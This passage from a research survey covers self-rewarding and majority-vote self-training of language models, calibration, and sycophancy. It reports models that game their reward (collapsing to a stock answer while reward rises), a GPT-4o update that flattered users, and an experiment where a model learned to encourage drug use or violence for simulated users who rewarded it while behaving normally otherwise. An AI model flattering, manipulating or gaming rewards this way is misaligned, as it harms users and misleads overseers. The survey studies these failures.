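| Llama-3-8B, rubric | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, implicit reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
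| Zephyr-7B, rubric | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |

They suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop. The drop occurred in the implicit-reward runs even though these included a length penalty and some of the original preference data. It is a sign of trouble, but a win rate can't show which traits changed.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent such a decline by training the judge as well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered prompts, scored its answers, and then compared pairs of its own judgements to choose the more accurate one. The researchers used DPO to train the model on the preferred answers and, in the first two of four rounds, on the preferred judgements too. To control length, they chose the shortest answer among those with nearly the highest score.

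Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for self-rewarding training with the same length control. Average answer length rose only slightly, from 1,899 to 2,003. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the method also improved agreement with human evaluators, although the gains slowed in later rounds.

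The extra layer of judging had its own biases. The model tended to prefer longer judgements, so the researchers had to filter those as well. As training went on, it also increasingly favoured judgements that gave high scores and whichever judgement it saw first. Training the judge may delay the problem, but a model that grades its own grading still has no outside standard to check it against.

### What the theoretical guarantees cover

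Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding training can succeed from a poor start. Their proof concerns a simplified loop without a rubric, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

rₜ(y | x) = log πₜ(y | x)

The main result relies on four conditions:

- The set of models that training can reach includes the ideal result of the update.
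- The model's most likely answer to any prompt always has a probability of at least c, where c is greater than zero.
- That answer always leads its closest rival by a log-probability margin of at least γ, which is also greater than zero.
- The penalty for moving away from the previous model has a small weight β, no more than about 1/√n, where n is the number of answer pairs per round.

Under these conditions, Fu and colleagues bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, after T rounds that share is very likely to be at most about

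1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ measures the initial model's uncertainty. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially as the rounds continue, so the initial uncertainty soon has little effect.

The top answer is simply the one that the model considers most likely, and nothing in the bound refers to whether it is true or fair. If training minimises the loss in the proof exactly, the next model is

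πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

This makes likely answers more likely without changing their order, much as a low sampling temperature does. Suppose a model makes the nurse a woman in 60 per cent of its stories and a man in 40 per cent. With β set to 1 for illustration, the share of women rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. The theorem uses a much smaller β, which would make the change faster. If the 60 per cent answer were the correct solution to a mathematics problem, the same change would be a large improvement, and the guarantee applies equally to both cases.

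In Fu and colleagues' result, only the initial model's uncertainty fades, while its preferences become stronger. They present the result as a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases, which is more than the theorem proves. A proof about rubric scores would have a similar limitation if it bounded only the score the model gives itself, because a judge with the writer's bias would score the biased answers highly.

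### Bad labels or a worsening judge?

A self-rewarding model may get worse because its judge's errors do the same damage in each round, or because training makes the judge less accurate. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* by adding a control in which a frozen copy of the original model did all the judging. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds on safety-related prompts and used GPT-5 as an outside judge.

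In the ordinary runs, three of the four models improved. GPT-5 rated 89.9 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers safe before training and 92.2 per cent after. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent, although nobody had tampered with its data. It had started as a less accurate judge of its own answers, agreeing with GPT-5 on 71.8 per cent of them, compared with 84.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

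The researchers then reversed some of Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts to see how much the verdicts' accuracy mattered. When the verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5 80.6 per cent of the time, the model still improved by 0.3 points over three rounds, but when they agreed 72.1 per cent of the time, it lost 13.3 points.

Most of that loss came from the feedback between writer and judge. The self-judging model and the frozen-judge control had the same first update, but over the next two rounds the self-judging model lost a further 12.8 points while the control lost 0.1. When initial agreement was just 17 per cent, the self-judging model lost a further 48.8 points and the control lost 6.0. This is the clearest evidence here that a model can amplify errors by judging its own answers, beyond the direct harm of bad labels.

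The experiment is less direct evidence about traits such as flattery, because the researchers introduced errors by reversing verdicts at random instead of favouring a particular habit. It also treats GPT-5's verdicts as correct. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that most models are probably related to some degree through distillation or similar training data, so GPT-5 may share some of the tested models' biases.

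Freezing the judge also prevents it from improving. When the verdicts were not altered, Llama-3.1-8B finished with 92.2 per cent safe answers when it judged itself and 91.5 per cent with the frozen judge, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in the judge's agreement with GPT-5 was clearer. Agreement rose to 91.1 per cent when the model judged itself and stayed at 84.8 per cent when the judge was frozen.

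A judge can improve by training on its own verdicts when it isn't also writing the answers. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to compare pairs of existing answers, rewarding verdicts that were consistent across repeated attempts and earlier rounds. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five outside benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, slightly above the 72.5 it reached with reinforcement learning on labelled data. It also became less sensitive to the order in which the answers appeared. The judge's mistakes could affect its later verdicts, but not the answers it would see next.

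## Does self-training make models overconfident?

A model that learns from its own judgements can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The risk is greatest when training rewards the model for being confident or for giving answers that agree with each other, because researchers often use those same signals to tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy often rises as well, at least for a while, so the same training run can make a model both more accurate and more overconfident.

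To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
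| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 10 points, or 0.10. The model is underconfident in the last row, but ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so a rising ECE indicates overconfidence only if confidence is above accuracy. If, after self-training, the model gets 75 questions right instead of 73 and has 99 per cent confidence in every answer, its accuracy improves slightly but its ECE rises to 0.24. *EpiCaR* also reports a rise in both accuracy and ECE for STaR.

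### Repeated revision without retraining

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether repeated self-improvement makes models overconfident. They tested two models on all 57 subjects of MMLU: Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. In the basic loop, the model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer and revised the answer, then repeated the process. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answers.

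The paper concludes that ECE rose steadily over the rounds. By the fifth round, both models were less accurate on their most confident answers. The paper gives these results only in charts, which show a less uniform pattern. The DeepSeek model's ECE started high and stayed high. Llama-2's accuracy fell as the basic loop continued, so its ECE could have risen even if its confidence had stayed the same.

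The ECE values are also surprisingly large. Llama-2's ECE stayed below about 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. A model that guessed at random on MMLU's four-option questions with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0.75. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers measured confidence.

Most of this experiment changed only the prompt, so it provides little evidence on whether overconfidence passes through training data. The researchers finetuned both models only once, on a dataset from an earlier paper about self-correction, and neither model trained repeatedly on its own answers. Finetuning improved Llama-2's accuracy and calibration but worsened both in the DeepSeek model.

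### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning from majority votes does change the weights in every round. Its reward is agreement among the model's answers, which takes the place of the rubric scores in self-rewarding training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics:

1. The researchers took 16 problems without their answers.
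2. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem.
3. Software extracted the final answers, and the most common one became the pseudo-label.
4. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the pseudo-label and 0 if it didn't.
5. One training update made the rewarded solutions more likely, and the updated model voted on the next 16 problems.

Researchers call this loop test-time reinforcement learning when they run it on the test questions. Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident in the text it writes.

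Voting can improve a model because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions. It answers 70 of them correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 correctly 40 per cent of the time, so a single answer is right 54 per cent of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its more common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 per cent.

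One standard measure of a model's confidence is the share of votes for the winning answer. Before training, the winning answers had 60 per cent of the votes and were right 70 per cent of the time, so the model was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. After training, they had 100 per cent of the votes but were still right 70 per cent of the time. This change, which improved the model's single answers, also made it overconfident, with an ECE of 0.30.

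*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is correct.

### When more votes make the label worse

A vote can produce a wrong pseudo-label because the model usually gives the wrong answer, or because an unlucky sample hides its usual answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's more likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the sampled vote differs from the more likely answer. The probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

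U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When B is 0, U equals V. When B is 1, U equals 1 − V, because only an unlucky sample can produce the correct label. If a single solution is right with probability a, then with m votes V is at most exp(−2m(a − ½)²). Extra votes therefore remove the sampling error quickly but do not affect B.

Take a question that the model gets right 40 per cent of the time, so that B is 1.

| Votes | V | Chance that the pseudo-label is wrong |
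|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 129 | 1% | 99% |

For a question the model gets right 60 per cent of the time, the last column would instead give the chance that the label is right. Sampling more solutions makes labels more reliable on questions the model usually gets right and less reliable on questions it usually gets wrong. Without outside information, nobody can tell the two kinds of question apart, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

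Training then makes the majority larger. In the selection equation, if agreeing with a majority vote that is consistently wrong raises a solution's reward by 0.5, the correct answer's share falls from 40 to about 5 per cent in five rounds.

Wang and colleagues recorded an extreme case with Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Nearly all of the model's pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The share of solutions that agreed with the majority answer still rose towards 100 per cent, while accuracy fell from only 0.8 per cent to zero. If agreement counts as confidence, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) came close to the maximum of 1.

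In their main experiment, which covered five models and six benchmarks, they scored each model at the end of training rather than at its best checkpoint. The table shows how many of the 30 runs for each type of reward had each outcome. Wang and colleagues designed the method in the last row, which makes smaller updates when the majority is weak and sometimes retrains the model on its earlier unanimous answers.

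| Reward | More accurate than at the start | Less accurate | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Majority vote | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Majority vote, with caution about weak majorities | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the changes are small, but rewarding confidence and rewarding agreement clearly had different effects. Even runs that weren't counted as collapses could lose most of their accuracy. Trained with majority votes, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Those questions have up to ten options, so the final score is about what a model would get by always choosing the same letter.

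### Early gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues compared majority-vote rewards with rewards based on the true answers, testing the models on competition problems outside the training data. The two methods performed about equally well for the first part of training. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each of the three training sets.

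In majority-vote training on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Majority-vote training on another set, MATH, also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

The collapsed model wrote a string of essentially random tokens and then gave the same stock answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because solutions that all end in the same answer always agree. The average reward jumped just as test accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model had suddenly improved. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. The training problems themselves still don't need labels.

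*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for about 500 updates of majority-vote training, then converged on a single output. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining gained reliably from majority-vote training. Rewarding a model's certainty about its own text led to collapse in every setting tested.

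This result is less encouraging than the 23 improvements out of 30 in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which included several general-purpose models. One likely reason is that Rahman and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on others, whereas test-time training uses the same questions for both. A model can learn to give its most common answer to a familiar question without getting better at new ones.

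Agreement among a model's answers can also rise faster than their accuracy without a collapse in performance. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Yang, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems, using majority votes in one case and the true answers in another. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes. Once it peaked, after about 125 updates, accuracy stopped improving. Majority-vote training raised accuracy from 7.5 to 22.1 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for training on the true answers. The last figure is an upper bound because the model was trained on the answers to the same problems used to test it.

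### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote training corrects some wrong majorities. If each question affected only its own answer, this could not happen, because training would only reinforce the answer the model already preferred. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the corrections by the fact that each training update combines many questions and changes weights they all share. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own solutions caused less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question.

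The researchers calculated two updates from the same solutions, one using majority votes and the other using true answers. They compared the updates' directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposing ones. After correcting for sampling noise, the cosine was within about 0.01 of 1 in all five models.

The wrong labels had little effect because their errors pointed in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while the correct signals shared a direction and added up. Suppose a fraction ε of the questions have wrong labels. Let ρₑ be the average similarity between the errors those labels cause, and ρ_g the average similarity between the updates from true answers. In a large batch, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the true update, approaches

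ε · (sₑ/s_g) · √(ρₑ/ρ_g)

where sₑ and s_g are the typical sizes of a single error and a single true update. If the errors have nothing in common, ρₑ is 0 and so is the whole expression, however many labels are wrong. If they share a direction, no batch size removes the problem.

To test this, the researchers changed some of the true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either by picking labels at random or by marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

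| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, some changed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, some changed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, more changed by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| The model's confidence | not applicable | 0.902 |

Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. Random mistakes were harmless, but the same number of mistakes with a common cause almost eliminated the signal. Rewarding confidence has a milder form of this problem, because it favours confident solutions on every question. A separately trained reward model, which had also learned to prefer certain kinds of response, scored 0.982.

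Rahman and colleagues' experiments fit this account. The researchers replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels corrupted, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

Updates that each point in nearly the right direction can still produce a different final model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates with either majority-vote rewards or rewards based on true answers, then scored its majority answers on 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. Majority-vote training did help on some difficult problems. The model's majority answer became correct on 13 of 66, and none of these problems was deliberately included in its training.

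The same runs provide some of the most direct evidence of overconfidence. With majority-vote training, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training questions grew from 9 to 15 points, but it stayed at 9 or 10 points when the model trained with true answers. Agreement grew more than accuracy even though each update in the majority-vote run pointed in roughly the right direction.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to work when errors are specific to individual questions, the current model produces the labels, and training keeps supplying new and varied questions. They expect failure when many questions share a misconception or when training returns to the same questions until errors build up. Wang and colleagues' failed AIME run did not meet the condition about new questions, because it went through the same 30 problems up to 240 times.

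Repetition can't explain every collapse, though. The DAPO run used 16 problems per update, and its accuracy peaked before it had gone through 10,000 of its 17,398 problems. Small batches may have contributed, since Wilson and colleagues found that the shared signal dominated only in batches of more than a few dozen questions. They measured this in a different model, so the explanation is tentative.

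### Checking, abstaining and recalibrating

Evidence from outside the model is the most direct way to correct a wrong majority. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liao, Röhrich and colleagues had a small coding model translate each solution into a Python program, which an interpreter ran. If the result matched the solution's answer, that solution counted as five votes instead of one, so three verified solutions could outvote ten unverified ones.

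On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7 per cent before training, 15.8 per cent after ordinary majority-vote training and 20.8 per cent with verification. The difference between the two methods is only one and a half problems out of 30, but verification did better in all 15 comparisons across five models and three benchmarks. The difference was much larger on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while checking solutions with a logic solver raised it to 78.5 per cent.

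The checker has to be reasonably accurate, but it doesn't have to be more capable than the model it checks. In two of three models, accuracy was almost as high when the model in training wrote the checking programs itself. The usual checker was right about 73 per cent of the time, and discarding every solution that failed its check worked less well than giving verified solutions extra votes. With a much weaker checker, the labels became less stable than under ordinary voting.

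Where no outside check exists, a developer can at least ignore close votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common form of reinforcement learning instead gives each solution that matches the winning answer more weight when that answer has a smaller share of the votes, and so is less trustworthy. The method divides rewards by their spread within each group of solutions, so if a fraction f of the solutions match the winning answer, each of them gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f). That weight is 2 when the winner has 20 per cent of the votes and 0.5 when it has 80 per cent.

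One method rewards an answer only if it has at least 37.5 per cent of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that are both rare and unusually uncertain. With 32 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9 per cent on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 16.8 per cent under ordinary voting. With 64 votes, the advantage shrank to 3.8 points, as expected if withholding rewards when the vote is unclear mainly protects against unlucky samples.

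Abstaining was not enough without the penalties for rare answers. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 1.9 per cent to 8.4 per cent with the full method, but fell to 1.2 per cent when the penalties were removed. The method also did worse than ordinary voting for the same model on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems. Yan and colleagues suggest that different ways of writing the same number split the vote, so the method abstained too often and the model had too little to learn from.

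A wrong answer with a clear majority passes both thresholds. In the earlier example, where the model was right 40 per cent of the time, the wrong answer would get about 60 per cent of the votes and lead by 20 points. Abstaining therefore reduces V but does not change B.

Better training before majority-vote training can reduce how often the majority answer is wrong. Rahman and colleagues further pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then finetuned it on worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model substantially, though it had not improved the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Finetuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

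The evidence for recalibrating the model's confidence between rounds is weaker. Yang and colleagues adjusted confidence scores from earlier updates to match the current model and used the combined scores to weight its votes. They also gave less influence to questions on which nearly all its answers agreed. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.3 per cent accuracy on three benchmarks, up from 51.6 per cent with ordinary voting.

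Huang and colleagues tested temperature scaling in their prompting loop. This calibration method adjusts a model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. They applied it before the loop, after every round, or once at the end. In the abstract, they state that calibrating after every round reduced expected calibration error (ECE) the most. In the introduction, results and conclusion, they instead favour calibrating once at the end and describe ECE as still relatively high when they calibrated after every round.

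In Llama-2, calibrating before the loop or after every round left expected calibration error (ECE) higher than in the loop without calibration. Huang and colleagues suggest that each new revision shifts the model's confidence again, making earlier corrections inaccurate. Calibrating at the end avoids this, but it corrects only the confidence, so temperature scaling can't restore a correct answer that training has already replaced with a popular wrong one.

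## Does sycophancy grow when people choose which outputs are kept?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. People often like agreement, so the trait could easily spread when users decide which outputs a model learns from. Experiments and one well-documented product failure suggest this can happen. But selection sometimes reduces sycophancy instead, and there is little evidence about its effect over several generations.

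### Measuring sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of quite different behaviour. In SycEval, the tester asks mathematical and medical questions, argues against the model's correct answers and counts how often the model abandons them. In the Perez test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with the user about half the time. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, including forum posts by people asking whether they behaved badly. A judge model checks whether the reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

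A count of abandoned answers can mislead, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a suggestion moves it:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)
push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If the push is 1, a model that gave its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested one 30 per cent can switch, because its lead was 0.69. A model that gave them 95 and 1 per cent had a lead of 4.55, so it keeps its answer even though the suggestion moved it just as far.

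Post-training multiplied the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty across five families of open models. Self-training often makes models more confident too. A lineage could therefore seem to become less sycophantic on this kind of test while giving the user's opinion as much weight as before.

### From approval to training data

Sycophancy could grow through a loop in which users approve of agreeable replies, the developer trains on those replies, and the next model produces more agreeable candidates for users to choose from. The selection equation describes this process, with agreement as the rewarded trait.

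There is some evidence that people reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as chatbot users do, but they haven't tested this.

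A reward model trained on such ratings can learn the same bias. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that went along with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

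On the other prompts, the reward models favoured correction. As a result, when the researchers sampled several replies from a finetuned model and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward models favoured agreement and reduced it where they favoured correction. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports another exception, that the public reward model Starling-RM did not make feedback on poems more sycophantic, contrary to Sharma and colleagues' results.

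The average score doesn't settle the direction once selection becomes strong. Shapira and colleagues show that the share of agreeing replies changes by

p(1 − p) × (A − C)/Z

Here p is the original share, and k is the strength of the optimization. A and C are the averages of exp(k · reward) among agreeing and correcting replies, and Z is the same average over all replies. If the model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the share changes little. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few very appealing flattering replies can outweigh a low average reward.

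This matters for repeated training because k grows by 1 every round when the judge is fixed and there are many candidates. Suppose 20 per cent of replies agree with a false belief. Replies that correct it always get a reward of 0.5. Of the replies that agree, nine in ten get 0 and one in ten is charming enough to get 1.5.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that agree | 20% | 17% | 21% | 36% | 58% | 79% |

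Agreeing replies receive an average reward of only 0.15, less than a third of the reward for corrections, so sycophancy falls in the first round. In later rounds, the charming replies become the most common. A developer who tested the model only after the first round would conclude that selection was making it more honest.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues measured how much preference training increases sycophancy in practice. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a checkpoint from each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as sycophantic.

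| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
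| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT was 11.7 points, on OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, and came during a reinforcement learning stage that followed preference training.

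Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. Human approval could still have played a part earlier, because frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the supervised fine-tuning data. If those models were sycophantic, the open models could have learned sycophancy from their outputs. The researchers couldn't check this because the frontier models' training methods are secret.

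The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while post-trained models abandoned them more often. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

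SycEval finds the opposite ranking, with base models yielding to objections most. One possible reason is that its rebuttals include arguments and citations, whereas this objection offered neither a reason nor another answer. Yao and colleagues also cite work by Blank and colleagues in which preference training accounts for most of the growth in yielding, so the question remains open.

### The GPT-4o update

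OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

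OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well in such a trial.

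This was a single update that combined several changes, not a series of generations with sycophancy measured at each step. OpenAI did not give sycophancy scores from before and after the update or isolate the effect of the ratings. The episode is good evidence that ordinary product testing can miss a sharp rise in sycophancy, but weaker evidence about what caused it.

### Repeated training on user ratings

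In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training, over repeated rounds. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They continued until the ratings stopped improving.

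On political questions, the model often agreed with users from the start, and it agreed more over time until it endorsed even the most extreme views. In therapy-style conversations, it learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted approval. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

This growth was hard to detect. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful validation, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Scores on standard sycophancy benchmarks often barely changed, even when every user rewarded harmful replies. The average score on ordinary prompts can therefore stay flat while sycophancy grows sharply in particular conversations.

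This experiment is the most direct evidence that sycophancy can grow over repeated rounds of selection by users, but language models played the users, and the researchers prompted them to reward bad behaviour. It shows what training does with biased ratings, but not how biased real ratings are. The direct evidence is thin because neither this experiment nor the GPT-4o episode measures sycophancy across generations trained on answers that real people chose, and Roe and colleagues' preference-training experiments left sycophancy out.

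### The Narcissus Hypothesis

Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, looked for a trend across models already released. They propose that training on human feedback and recycled conversations makes each generation keener to please. To test this, they collected published personality-test results for 31 models, from BART in 2019 to GLM4 in late 2024. They rescaled each trait to run from 0 to 1 and combined them:

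score = (O + C + A − N − E + 2)/5

The letters stand for openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism and extraversion. A higher score is supposed to indicate a stronger tendency to present oneself in a socially desirable way. The score rose by 0.0466 a year, a trend very unlikely to be due to chance.

The rise is weak evidence about recycled data, which the study did not measure. Successive releases also differ in size, architecture and post-training. Several of the oldest models had no training as assistants, while most of the later ones did. In the study's table, Llama 2 7B scored 53.2 out of 100 for agreeableness and its chat version scored 76.2, although both share the same pretraining. That difference equals about four years of increase at the study's average rate.

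The tests also changed over time, with most of the oldest models taking one questionnaire and many of the newer ones taking another in a different format. Cadei and Internò acknowledge that a sound comparison would give every model the same tests under the same conditions. And a personality questionnaire doesn't show whether a model would endorse a user's false belief.

### When users' tastes change too

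People who talk to a flattering model every day may come to expect flattery. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* represents this with two update rules. Each output has features, such as tone or topic, and users' tastes at round t are weights wₜ on those features. Users are more likely to select an output that better matches these weights.

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − s) · p_ref(x) + s · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)
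wₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) · wₜ + a · (average features of the new model's outputs)

Here pₜ(x) is the share of the model's outputs that are x, p_ref is a fixed set of reference data, and s is the fraction of training data that users selected from the model's outputs. Hₜ(x) is the factor by which their selection multiplies x's share. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly people's tastes move towards what they see.

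When s is 1, the loop can settle on any single output, with users' tastes fully adapted to it. The proof guarantees this only if that output already dominates. With two kinds of reply whose features are unrelated, many candidates and a selection strength of 1, the loop would be guaranteed to settle on agreement only if more than 87.5 per cent of replies agreed at the start and users' tastes were already close to agreement.

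Outside that range, changing tastes can work against sycophancy. Suppose that 10 per cent of replies agree with the user, agreement starts with a reward advantage of 0.5, and a is 0.1. With fixed tastes, agreement reaches 91 per cent by round nine. With changing tastes, it peaks at 39 per cent in round nine and falls back to 11 per cent by round 20, because users mostly see corrections and come to prefer them. If agreement starts at 30 per cent, it becomes dominant. The model assumes that people grow to like whatever they see most, though real users might tire of flattery.

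Enough reference data removes this dependence on the starting point. The theory guarantees a single long-run outcome if

s · (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1

where L₁ and L₂ limit how strongly one round of selection can respond to changes in the model and in users' tastes. The guarantee is extremely cautious. At a selection strength of 1, it requires users' selections to make up less than 0.3 per cent of the training data.

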